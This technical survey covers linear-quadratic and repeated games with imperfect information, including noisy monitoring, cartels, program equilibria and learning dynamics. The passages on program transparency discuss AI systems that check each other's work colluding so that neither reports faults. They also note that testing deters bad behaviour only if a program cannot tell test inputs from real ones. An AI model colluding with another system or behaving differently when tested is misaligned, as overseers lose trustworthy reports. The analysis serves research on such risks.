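| **Agent 1 is on a schedule** | $0.5s^2$, $s^2$ | unbounded |

Without noise, each agent did better on a schedule whatever its partner did. With noise, each agent wants at least one of them to watch the queue, but prefers that the other do it. If the agents choose publicly and irrevocably whether to have access to the queue, there are two equilibria in which exactly one of them watches, and the watcher loses twice as much as its partner. Their combined loss in either equilibrium is $1.5s^2$, compared with $1.155s^2$ if both watched.

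A little noise is enough to cause this reversal. Suppose the agents start with a backlog of 1 and discount future losses at a rate of 0.1. If the standard deviation of the shocks over one unit of time is above about 0.035, an agent whose partner is on a schedule would rather watch.

An agent can also respond to shocks without watching its partner's work. Suppose both agents see a log of the requests that arrive and leave at random, but not how many are still waiting. Each can compute what the backlog should be if both do their share, and work from that figure. They then have the same incentives as the "open-loop" players studied by Sun and Yong. Each agent works at 0.707 times the computed gap and loses $0.530s^2$, less than when both watch the queue. But if either agent makes a mistake, neither will ever notice or correct it.

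### Noisy readings that everyone shares

Now suppose a single agent manages the queue and sees only noisy readings of it. Let $v$ be the standard error of the agent's average reading over one unit of time. The agent can use a Kalman filter, the standard way to estimate the state of a linear system from Gaussian measurements. The filter moves its estimate $\hat x$ forward using the agent's own effort, then shifts it towards each new reading by an amount that depends on how reliable the readings are.

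The agent knows its own effort, so it can allow for that effort exactly. The estimation error therefore doesn't depend on what the agent does, and its variance settles at $sv$. This lets the agent design the filter separately from its rule for choosing effort, a result called the separation principle. It then works at 1.0 times $\hat x$, the same coefficient it would use if it saw the queue perfectly. Its average loss is $s^2 + sv$, where the second term is the loss added by noisy readings.

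Separation can also hold with two players who see the same readings. Yu and Yue (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game with Partial Observation*, prove this for continuous-time zero-sum games. One difficulty is that the players' actions and the readings depend on each other. Because the game is linear, Yu and Yue can split the state and the readings into a part that would have occurred if nobody had acted and a part due to the actions. They allow only actions that depend on information available from both the actual readings and the readings that would have occurred without any actions, and show that the two sets of readings are then equally informative. They can then replace the state with its estimate and solve an ordinary zero-sum game with one Riccati equation.

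In their solution, the estimate takes account of what both players actually do. In the backlog game, it matters whether the agents can do this. If both see the same readings and each other's effort, each works at 0.577 times the estimate. If they see only the readings, an agent that slacks off misleads its partner for a while. The partner's filter assumes that the work was done, and corrects the error only gradually as the readings come in. A calculation for this report gives the effort $g$ per unit of estimated gap:

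$$g^2\left(2 + \frac{s}{s+4gv}\right) = 1.$$

With perfect readings, $g$ is 0.577. It rises to 0.597 when $v$ is a tenth of $s$ and to 0.663 when $v = s$, and it approaches 0.707 as the readings become useless. Noisy observation therefore moves the agents' incentives gradually from the feedback case to the open-loop case. When $v = s$, hiding the agents' efforts from each other lowers each agent's loss from $1.577s^2$ to $1.543s^2$. Making the readings noisier is still a bad idea, because most of this loss comes from the estimation error.

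In zero-sum games, players have no such reason to hide their efforts from each other. Sun and Yong prove that, even with noise in the state, open-loop and closed-loop play lead to the same outcome in a zero-sum LQ game if both equilibria exist.

### Actions that carry information

Separation can fail when players have private signals, even if they all want the same thing. Witsenhausen's counterexample of 1968 has a team of two controllers who act once each. The first sees a number $x_0$ and may shift it to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second sees $x_1$ plus noise and has to guess it. The team pays for the size of the shift and for the error in the guess:

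$$k^2u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2.$$

Suppose $x_0$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the noise has standard deviation 1, and $k = 0.2$. The best pair of linear rules has a team cost of about 0.96. If the first controller instead shifts every positive $x_0$ to 5 and every negative one to −5, the second controller only has to tell 5 from −5, which it can almost always do, and the team's cost falls to about 0.40.

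The first controller signals to the second through its shift. A linear rule can only scale $x_0$, so it cannot make the signal easier to read in this way. Ho and Chu's condition for linear rules to be optimal fails here because the first controller changes what the second observes without passing on its own observation.

Players might want to mislead each other. When they can, an equilibrium may not exist unless we restrict their strategies, as Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) warn in *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*. They therefore allow only linear strategies, as do the other recent papers on LQG games with private signals discussed below.

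### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose two players each have private information about the state and act on their own estimates of it. To predict player 2's action, player 1 has to estimate player 2's estimate. Player 2 does the same, so player 1 also has to estimate what player 2 thinks player 1 believes, and so on. Each new level may add information a player needs to track. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) note in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* that researchers already knew around 1970 that the best strategies might need the whole history of a game rather than a finite summary of it.

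The chain does not arise if one player sees the state perfectly or follows a schedule. Guan and colleagues list such cases among the games solved early on, where the separation principle still holds.

The common-information approach deals with some games in which both players have private signals. Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues introduced it for games with finitely many states in 2013 and extended it to LQ games the following year. It divides what each player knows into a common part and a private part, and gives each player an imaginary coordinator who knows only the common part. The coordinator chooses a rule for which action its player takes after each possible private signal. Because both coordinators have the same information, they can work backwards from the end of the game, treating their common belief about the state and the private signals as the state.

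The method needs one strong assumption, that the common belief does not depend on the strategies the players have used. It holds, for example, if all actions are public and every player publishes its readings one period late. The published readings and actions then determine what everyone should believe about the past, without anyone having to infer why a player acted as it did. A player also gains nothing by using an action to mislead others about a reading, since the reading is about to be published. If the readings stay private, the actions are evidence about them, and how to interpret them depends on the players' strategies.

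### Reading a rival's estimate from its offers

Hambly and colleagues study this harder case, in which two players get private noisy signals of a changing state and see each other's past actions, but never each other's signals. Each player's action is a known matrix times its own estimate of the state. If that matrix is invertible, a player can calculate its rival's last estimate from its rival's last action.

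The paper adds this step to the Kalman filter. A player first uses its rival's last action to correct its estimate of the previous state. It then moves the corrected estimate forward by one period and adjusts it in light of its own new signal. With one unknown number, the correction is

$$\hat x_1^+ = \hat x_1 + J\,(\hat x_2 - \hat x_1), \qquad J = \frac{\Sigma_1 - C}{\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2C},$$

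where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the error variances of the two estimates and $C$ is their covariance. If player 1's initial estimate has a variance of 100 and player 2's has a variance of 1, and their errors are independent, player 1 moves 99 per cent of the way to player 2's estimate. After the correction, both players have the same estimate of the previous state. They differ only in their newest signals.

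Meir Pachter's 2017 paper on the zero-sum version had left out this correction. Hambly and colleagues show that the resulting estimates are inconsistent, because a player's current estimate differs from the estimate it expects to hold later.

They test their method on a simulated negotiation. A buyer and a seller exchange simultaneous offers for 10 rounds, starting at 10 and 90, over a good whose true value starts at 50 and drifts randomly. The buyer aims for 5 per cent below the true value and the seller for 5 per cent above it. Both also pay for changing their offers and for ending far apart. The buyer's signals are much noisier than the seller's, with a variance of 100 compared with 1. An agreement means that the final offers are within 3 of each other. Each row shows the number of agreements in 500 runs:

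| | Ignoring what offers reveal | Using what offers reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer is badly informed | 253 | 371 |
| Both are badly informed | 247 | 367 |
| Both are well informed | 470 | 470 |

In the first case, the correction cuts the mean squared error of the buyer's estimate from 35.9 to 17.4. It also lowers the average cost of both players, including the seller, whose offers reveal its private information. The seller gains because it wants a deal and the buyer's offers are better informed. In a further test, the seller cares more about reaching a deal and the buyer cares more about the price. The correction again produces more agreements, 442 instead of 342. But in the runs that end in agreement with or without the correction, it lowers the average price from 49.6 to 48.6, so the buyer gains at the seller's expense.

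These results show that the correction is useful, but the paper wrongly treats it as an exact Bayesian update. Suppose both players predict a value of 50 with an error variance of 10, and then each gets an independent signal with the same error variance. The buyer's signal is 60, so its estimate rises to 55. It should expect the seller's signal to be about 55 and the seller's estimate to be about 52.5, because the seller also started from 50. Under the paper's formula, the buyer instead expects the seller's estimate to be 55. If the seller's estimate is 55, that is new evidence of a higher value, and the buyer should raise its own estimate to 56.7, but the formula leaves it at 55.

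The paper's proof of a Nash equilibrium relies on the same mistake, so its rules are in general only approximate best replies. The proof also assumes that a player always knows the rule behind its rival's actions, even if the rival changes that rule. Without this assumption, a seller could secretly raise its offers to make the good look more valuable than it is. The formula for actions that reveal only part of an estimate has a separate error, because its derivation cancels a matrix that has no inverse. That case does not arise in the negotiation above, because the unknown value is a single number.

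### Estimation and control in a loop

In Guan and colleagues' zero-sum game, the players also cannot see each other's actions, so each knows only its own signals and past actions. To update its estimate, a player has to guess what its rival just did, which depends on the rival's own estimate. A player's estimation error therefore depends on the rival's strategy, and neither player can design its filter without knowing how the other will act.

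To stop the chain of beliefs, they assume that each player expects its rival's estimate to equal its own. This is the step that fails in the example of the buyer's estimate, but Guan and colleagues present it openly as their most restrictive assumption. Their algorithm repeats two passes:

1. Going forwards in time, take the players' control rules as given and compute their filters and the joint variance of their errors.
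2. Going backwards in time, take the filters as given and compute the control rules.

If the filters and rules stop changing, they form an approximate equilibrium. The passes converged in the paper's simulations, but the paper does not prove that they always will.

The test is a chase in two dimensions between a pursuer and an evader, each with noisy readings of their relative position. The comparison is with a slower method that alternates between the players' best replies and tracks one more level of belief each time. The pursuer's costs under the two methods differ by no more than 1 per cent when the sensors are equally good, by about 9 per cent when the pursuer sees almost perfectly and the evader is almost blind (the paper prints 8 per cent, but the costs beside it give 9), and by 4 per cent when the sensors are swapped.

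These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how close the players are to an equilibrium. They compare the pursuer's cost under two pairs of strategies, whereas closeness to equilibrium depends on how much each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Guan and colleagues also find that the strategies themselves can differ substantially when the sensors are very unequal and the evader's effort is lightly penalized.

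The simulations also measure how much having good sensors helps the pursuer. In the table, the changes to sensors and acceleration apply to one of the two directions, and the costs are in thousandths.

| Pursuer | Cost |
|---|---|
| Same abilities as the evader | 2.87 |
| 30 per cent less acceleration | 3.83 |
| Sensor noise variance of 50 instead of 1 | 7.57 |
| The same noisy sensor, but 50 per cent more acceleration | 5.54 |

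Extra acceleration makes up for only part of what the pursuer loses by seeing badly.

### Choosing whom to measure

With more agents, measuring all the others may take each agent more resources than it has. Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Games with Distributed Sparse Estimation*, let each agent decide which measurements to use. This method removes links from the way agents estimate, whereas Liu and colleagues' sparse rules, described earlier, remove them from the way agents act.

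The approach starts with the feedback equilibrium of the game without measurement noise. Each agent uses its rule from that equilibrium but applies it to its own estimate of everyone's state. The agent also uses that estimate to guess the others' actions, so its errors come partly from misjudging those actions.

At each step, the method computes filter weights close to the best ones, with a penalty for relying on each measurement. The penalty is larger for measurements of agents that matter less to the agent's own actions. If the weight on a measurement falls below a set fraction of its best value, the agent ignores that measurement. Otherwise it uses the best weight. This rule also keeps the estimates from getting steadily worse. Qiu and colleagues prove that an agent returns to the best weights once its uncertainty passes a level that depends on the penalties. In simulations of three robots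 keeping formation, they report much less communication and little change in the robots' paths.

The agents' control rules stay the same when the links change. If robot 1 stops measuring robot 2, robot 2 still acts as if robot 1 would respond to it. In an equilibrium, robot 2 would account for the missing link, just as an agent in the backlog game works harder when it knows its partner is not watching. The method therefore reduces measurement without changing the robots' incentives, which suits robots that a single designer has programmed. Robots with different owners might have reason to change their rules once they knew who was measuring whom.

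## Discrete moves, repeated play and deviations nobody sees

In the backlog game, we found each agent's effort by setting the gain from a slight change equal to the loss. A firm that can only undercut its rival or not can't change its move slightly. Its best reply jumps from one move to the other, so there is no derivative to set to zero and no Riccati equation to solve.

Repeated interactions often have no state either. Each round offers the same moves and payoffs whatever happened before, so players can respond to each other only by remembering past moves. This memory, which LQ theory usually excludes, makes both cooperation and the many equilibria possible here.

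### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two agents each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows their payoffs, with agent 1's first, and higher numbers are now better. The numbers come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), whose results on programs appear below.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
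|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so in a single round both defect. They also defect in every round if the number of rounds is known. Both will defect in the last round whatever has happened, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Suppose instead that after every round there is another with probability $\delta$. Agents who play forever but value each round at $\delta$ times the one before face the same calculation, so $\delta$ also measures patience.

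Agents on fixed schedules still defect in every round, because nothing they do changes the other's moves. If they see each other's past moves, both can cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Cooperating gives an average of 2 per round. Defecting gives 3 once and 0 afterwards, which averages $3(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

$$2 \ge 3(1-\delta), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \tfrac13.$$

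Observing each other raises the agents' payoffs from 0 to 2 here, whereas in the backlog game it made both worse off. An agent that sees its partner defect stops cooperating, rather than making up for what its partner failed to do.

The same kind of threat supports many other patterns. Patient agents could settle into an equilibrium in which agent 1 defects every second round while agent 2 always cooperates, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows more generally that two players who see each other's moves and are patient enough can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Defecting forever also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play.

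### A noisy alarm

Now suppose the agents cannot see each other's moves. After each round, both hear an alarm that is supposed to ring if somebody defected, but it is wrong with probability $e$. (They receive their payoffs only after the game ends, so payoffs give nothing away.) They cooperate until the alarm rings and then defect forever. Their average payoff $V$ while they are still cooperating satisfies

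$$V = 2(1-\delta) + \delta(1-e)V.$$

Defecting once gains 1 now but raises the chance of an alarm from $e$ to $1-e$. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

$$1-\delta \le \delta(1-2e)V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3-5e}.$$

Patient agents can do better by making the punishment milder, for instance by letting a public lottery decide whether an alarm counts. The punishment only has to cost a defector the 1 it gains. Since defecting adds $1-2e$ to the chance of an alarm, each alarm has to cost an agent $1/(1-2e)$ on average. Agents who always cooperate still set off an alarm with probability $e$ in each round, so their average payoff is at most $2 - e/(1-2e)$ if both always follow the same strategy. These are the results, calculated for this report:

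| Chance that the alarm is wrong | Lowest $\delta$ for cooperation | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | none | 0 |

Neither agent defects during cooperation, so every alarm that ends it is false, and both agents know this. They have to punish each other anyway, because otherwise each would gain by defecting. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) applies this reasoning to cartels. Its firms see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a price is low because a rival oversold or because demand was weak. A low enough price starts a price war even though no firm cheated.

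A better alarm lowers the patience needed and raises the best payoff. *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) proves more generally that a more informative signal expands the set of payoffs that pure-strategy equilibria can give. One signal is more informative than another, in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell, if adding noise to the first produces the second. For example, an alarm that is wrong 10 per cent of the time becomes one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time if someone flips its result with probability one eighth. Agents with the better alarm could agree to flip its result in public with that probability and play exactly as they would with the worse one, so the better alarm cannot shrink the set of payoffs they can achieve.

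This argument assumes that both agents see the same signal and the same flip, and base their play on nothing else. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes do better if each also uses its own past moves, which only it knows. For example, if the signal is more informative about its partner when an agent defects, the agent might occasionally defect at random and punish only on signals from those rounds. The limits on payoffs in the table therefore apply only to strategies that use the alarm alone.

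### Faster moves and weaker evidence

When agents observe each other perfectly, acting more often makes cooperation easier, because a defector gains less before its partner responds. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that shortening the rounds then has the same effect as lowering the interest rate. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but shorter rounds make it harder once the interest rate is small.

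To see why, replace the alarm with a meter that both agents read. Its readings fluctuate at random, and a defection lowers them slightly. If one agent defected for a whole year, the average reading for that year would be two standard deviations lower. The agents discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and they stop cooperating for good if the average reading for any round falls below a cutoff. This report calculated the best cutoff for rounds of different lengths:

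| Moves per year | Average time until a false alarm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,700 years | 2.00 |
| 12 | 91 years | 1.80 |
| 52 | 19 years | 1.31 |
| 100 | 8 years | 0.89 |
| 365 | – | 0 |

When the agents move 100 times a year instead of once, a single defection gains a hundredth as much, but it shifts the reading by only 0.2 standard deviations instead of 2. A defection makes a reading below the cutoff more than 350 times as likely with one move a year, but only 1.9 times as likely with 100. The agents therefore mostly punish bad luck at 100 moves a year, and with daily moves no cutoff deters defection.

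An annual review of the readings does not deter agents who move daily from defecting. An agent that has seen high readings for eleven months knows that it will pass the review, so it can safely defect in December. Both partners can plan for this from January, and each expects the other to help repair any run of low readings.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved that two firms choosing quantities cannot collude at all in the limit of very short rounds if three conditions hold:

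1. New information arrives continuously and with noise, without sudden events.
2. The firms can respond to it quickly.
3. What they see depends only on their total output.

In their numerical example, two colluding firms could ideally earn 12.5 per cent more than in the ordinary Cournot equilibrium. If they adjust output 100 times a year, they can earn at most 1.5 per cent more.

The third condition rules out punishing a cheater by making it pay its rival, which would not reduce the firms' total profit. That punishment requires knowing who cheated. If firms can tell from the price only that somebody oversold, any payment that discourages one firm from overselling gives the other a reason to oversell and collect it. Firms can then deter cheating only by giving up profits that both would have earned.

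A cartel that sold the amino acid lysine ran into this problem. Its members agreed on a target price, and when the price fell they accused each other but couldn't prove anything. They then had a trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and a firm that sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that two of the three conditions then no longer held, because the cartel had data on each firm, in monthly batches.

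The first condition matters just as much. Suppose the agents see occasional incidents instead of a meter, averaging one a year if both cooperate and five a year if one defects. Shortening the rounds reduces the chance of an incident per round by the same proportion in both cases, so an incident remains five times as likely after a defection. The formula for the alarm then gives a best average payoff of 1.75, however short the rounds are. If the incidents are instead good news that becomes rarer when somebody defects, the agents have to punish rounds without an incident. Almost every very short round has none, even when both cooperate, so cooperation fails.

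In LQ games, continuous time is usually a harmless simplification of short rounds. The efforts of 0.577 and 0.707 in the backlog game would hardly change if the agents acted at short intervals instead of continuously. But in the repeated game with a meter, the result depends on the order in which the limits are taken. The average payoff approaches 2 if the rounds have a fixed length and the interest rate goes to zero, but drops to 0 if the interest rate is fixed and the rounds shrink. A model written directly in continuous time assumes one of these results from the start.

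### Cartels that hid their own data

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members could learn about each other's sales. Makers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly typed its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Cartels in plasterboard and copper plumbing tubes gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) offer an explanation in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*.

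They separate three effects of better information. It helps firms detect cheating, helps the cartel set prices that suit current demand, and helps a firm that wants to cheat choose where and how to do it. Their main theorem covers cartels in which only the third effect operates. Each firm charges the monopoly price in its home market and stays out of the others' markets. It can always tell when another firm has entered its market, and it can set its price without knowing demand elsewhere. More information about the other firms therefore helps only a firm that plans to enter another's market, so the firms have to be more patient to keep the agreement.

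In one of their examples, ten firms each have a home market where demand is either high or low and tends to persist. A firm that sees only total sales doesn't know which markets are strong, so if it invades them it has to guess how far to undercut each home firm. If it sees everyone's prices and sales, it can undercut each one by just enough. With demand levels of 3 and 4, a cost of 1 for selling outside the home market, and a 90 per cent chance that demand stays the same, the formulas give a one-time gain from cheating of 10.4 with total sales only and 12.7 with full data. Full data also raises the lowest $\delta$ that sustains the agreement from 0.79 to 0.82.

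This is consistent with Kandori's theorem, which concerns public signals. Players can agree to ignore part of a public signal, and each can rely on the other to do so because both base their play on the same signal. A firm that privately learns which markets are strong can't commit to ignoring that information, and nobody else would know if it used it to plan an invasion. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result concerns a different change, shortening the rounds, which leaves less evidence in each one. For rounds of a given length, a more accurate price signal would still help the firms.

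The different conditions also help explain why the lysine cartel collected individual sales figures while the graphite cartel hid them. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe them, the lysine producers watched a common price, which could not reveal who was cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that the graphite and copper tube cartels divided up home markets, where a victim would notice an intruder. They find only weak statistical evidence that cartels with home markets share coarser data. In a companion paper, they give conditions under which full observation is best for collusion, which include repeated quantity competition with linear demand. But *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) documents at least one case of a cartel hiding information to deter cheating. When the bidding ring was worried about defection, it hid the winning bid from its designated losers,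 so a loser who wanted to cheat risked bidding too high and losing anyway.

### Reading the program instead of the move

All these players see evidence of what others have already done. If the players are programs, one can instead read another's code before either moves, and cooperation then requires neither patience nor repetition.

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program earn 2 each in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma above. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated earns at most 0.

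Such a program also defects against a harmless rewrite of itself. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this by looking at behaviour. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies can cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other's search. If a short enough proof that they cooperate exists, both will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement that they cooperate true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Andrew Critch and colleagues used a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies cooperate if the maximum length is large enough.

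A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. One solution is for each program to cooperate without simulating, with some probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise to copy what its opponent does in the simulation. A program that always defects against this one earns $3\varepsilon$ on average, so cooperation is an equilibrium if $1-\varepsilon \ge \tfrac13$. This is the same as the threshold for patience in the repeated game, because each further level of simulation corresponds to another round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies simulation-based programs more generally, using the probability that a program detects and punishes a deviation.

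### Deviations that leave no trace

People can rarely read a rival's complete code. They may query a model without seeing its weights, or know only which company trained it. Duclaux and colleagues model such partial knowledge with a transparency map $\tau_i$. If player $i$'s opponent submits the program $\pi$, player $i$'s program receives $\tau_i(\pi)$, a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. Under full transparency, $\tau_i(\pi)$ assigns probability 1 to $\pi$. If $\tau_i$ is constant, the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, so it gives no information about $\pi$.

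Player $i$ has undetectable deviations if, for every program $\pi$ it could submit, every distribution $\mu$ its program could receive and every action $x$, there is another program $\rho$ that

- looks the same as $\pi$ to the opponent, so that $\tau_{-i}(\rho) = \tau_{-i}(\pi)$, where $-i$ is the opponent; and
- plays $x$ when it receives $\mu$.

By the theorem, if both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. So in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect.

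To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but player 1's action is not its best reply to player 2's action. Player 1 can then submit a program that looks the same and plays the best reply. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it does the same thing, and player 1 gains. This contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium. Conversely, two programs that ignore their inputs and play a Nash equilibrium of the original game are always a program equilibrium.

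The players may know a lot about each other and still be unable to cooperate. If each program can see which company made its opponent, but every company makes both cooperative and uncooperative versions, a player can swap one version for the other unnoticed. Duclaux and colleagues give testing as another example. A tester who sees how a program behaves on certain inputs learns nothing about what it does on others, so the test deters bad behaviour only if the program can't tell test inputs from real ones.

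Open-loop play also follows from the fact that a player cannot respond to what it cannot see. A player whose deviations can't be detected takes its opponent's action as fixed, as an agent on a schedule does, even though the opponent's program may respond to many other things. Whether this is good for the players depends on which response they lose. Agents in the backlog game do better without their partners' help, while agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma lose the threat that kept them cooperating.

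The theorem doesn't cover cases between these extremes, where a deviation is only partly visible, as with the noisy alarm or the agents in the previous section who shared noisy readings of the backlog. It also doesn't imply that visible deviations lead to cooperation, since two programs that always defect remain in equilibrium under every transparency map.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

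Duclaux and colleagues then varied the transparency in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a library of eight programs that includes DupocBot, programs that simulate their opponents, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They proved how each pair plays, verified the proofs with the Lean proof checker, and computed all the equilibria.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. To see which group a population would reach, the experiment starts with a random mixture of programs and lets those that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. Adding two programs designed to cause trouble, one of which defects only against DupocBot, lowered this to 97.5 per cent.

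With partial transparency, each program receives a distribution over its possible opponents. It cooperates if the distribution puts a total weight of at least $\alpha$ on programs with which it would cooperate, so a higher $\alpha$ makes it more cautious. The distributions give more weight to programs that resemble the true opponent, either in behaviour or in how their code is written. The transparency level $t$ is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the distribution would remove on average. It ranges from 0 for no information to 1 for full transparency. The table shows the lowest $t$ at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

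| Caution $\alpha$ | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and distributions based on behaviour, both players defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20 per cent of the time.

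Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this because cooperation between AI systems can be a problem for the people who rely on them. If two systems are supposed to check each other's work and report faults, mutual cooperation means neither reports the other. On this reading, giving the systems more information about each other makes collusion easier, so a designer might prefer to limit that information.

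However, the thresholds depend heavily on how these programs use what they receive. Each program receives the whole distribution, in which the true opponent always has the highest probability unless the transparency is exactly zero. A program could therefore identify its opponent by picking the most likely entry, even at a transparency of 0.01. All eight instead add up weights and compare the total with $\alpha$. By the paper's definition, deviations are detectable far below the thresholds. The table measures how much evidence cautious programs need before they cooperate, and cleverer programs might cooperate with much less.

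The paper leaves open whether more transparency always enlarges the set of equilibrium outcomes. Kandori's argument for public signals doesn't apply directly, because more information can expose a deviation but also changes the input that every program receives, which may change how the program acts. The experiments give some reason to doubt that more transparency always enlarges the set. How DupocBot plays against two of the other programs depends on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs, and the thresholds above assume one answer. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but for more cautious programs it also appears at some low levels and not at the levels in between.

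## Simulations of algorithms that learn to play

The players in the previous sections know the game and work out their best strategies from it. Software agents more often learn by trying a strategy, seeing how well it does and adjusting it. Even in LQ games, where we can compute the equilibria exactly, agents that learn this way may reach a worse equilibrium than the expected one or never converge.

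### Two agents going downhill

In policy-gradient learning, an agent changes the numbers in its policy (the field's word for a strategy) by a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest, and then repeats. In the backlog game each agent has one such number, its effort $k_i$ per unit of backlog. If the backlog also grows by itself at rate $a$, agent 1's total loss from a starting backlog of 1 is

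$$J_1 = \frac{1 + k_1^2}{2(k_1 + k_2 - a)}.$$

With no growth, agents who start near the feedback equilibrium both approach its coefficient of 0.577. With $a = 2$, each agent has a coefficient of 1.549 and a loss of 1.55 in the symmetric equilibrium. If agent 1 starts slightly above 1.549, agent 2's best reply is to cut its own coefficient by 1.41 times the excess. Agent 1 then gains by doing even more, and the gap widens until agent 1 works at 3.732 times the backlog and agent 2 at 0.268 times. Their combined loss rises from 3.10 to 4.00.

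To see when this happens, let $c = k_1 + k_2 - a$ be the rate at which the backlog shrinks. Raising an agent's own coefficient increases the slope of its loss by $1/c$ per unit, which pushes the coefficient back down. Lowering its partner's coefficient reduces the slope by $k/c^2$ per unit, which pushes the agent's own coefficient up. If one coefficient rises and the other falls by the same amount, the net push back is $1/c - k/c^2$ per unit. This is negative when $k > c$, which is equivalent to $a > 1$, the same condition under which the game has unequal equilibria. The equal equilibrium is then a saddle. Agents with identical coefficients approach it, but any difference between their coefficients drives them away.

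*On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) studies the discrete-time version with players who repeatedly switch to their best replies. When two identical players have three equilibria, the equal one is a saddle, so the players end up in one of the unequal ones. (As printed, the theorem makes the equal equilibrium a saddle when it is the only one, but this contradicts both the surrounding text and the calculation above.) In all the paper's simulations, including those with unequal players, the middle equilibrium had the lowest combined cost, so best-reply learning does not reach the equilibrium that is best for the pair.

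### Learning that never settles

The agents may not reach any equilibrium when they have more numbers to learn. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) studied games without noise or a deadline in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*. They proved that gradient learning can stop only at a feedback equilibrium if the starting states vary in every direction. But if the equilibrium is a saddle, agents with randomly chosen initial policies have zero probability of converging to it, however close they start and however small their steps.

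To see how often games have an equilibrium that gradient learning avoids, they drew 1,000 random laws of motion for each setting of the other parameters, with two state variables and two players. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had such an equilibrium. They then ran gradient learning in two of these games. The agents started close to the equilibrium, moved away and ended up cycling around it. Averaging their policies over time did not give the equilibrium either.

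In zero-sum games, the equilibrium cannot be a saddle of this kind. The effect of player 1's change on player 2's slope is equal and opposite to the effect of player 2's change on player 1's slope, so the two effects cancel and cannot outweigh the push that returns each player to its own best reply. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves that methods that nest one player's learning inside the other's also converge from starting points far from the equilibrium.

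Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium…*, studied learning in games that are not zero-sum. Their games end at a fixed time and have random shocks and a unique equilibrium. The players use the natural policy gradient, which divides the ordinary gradient by the variance of the state. The paper shows that if the game meets a condition on its noise, the players' remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round.

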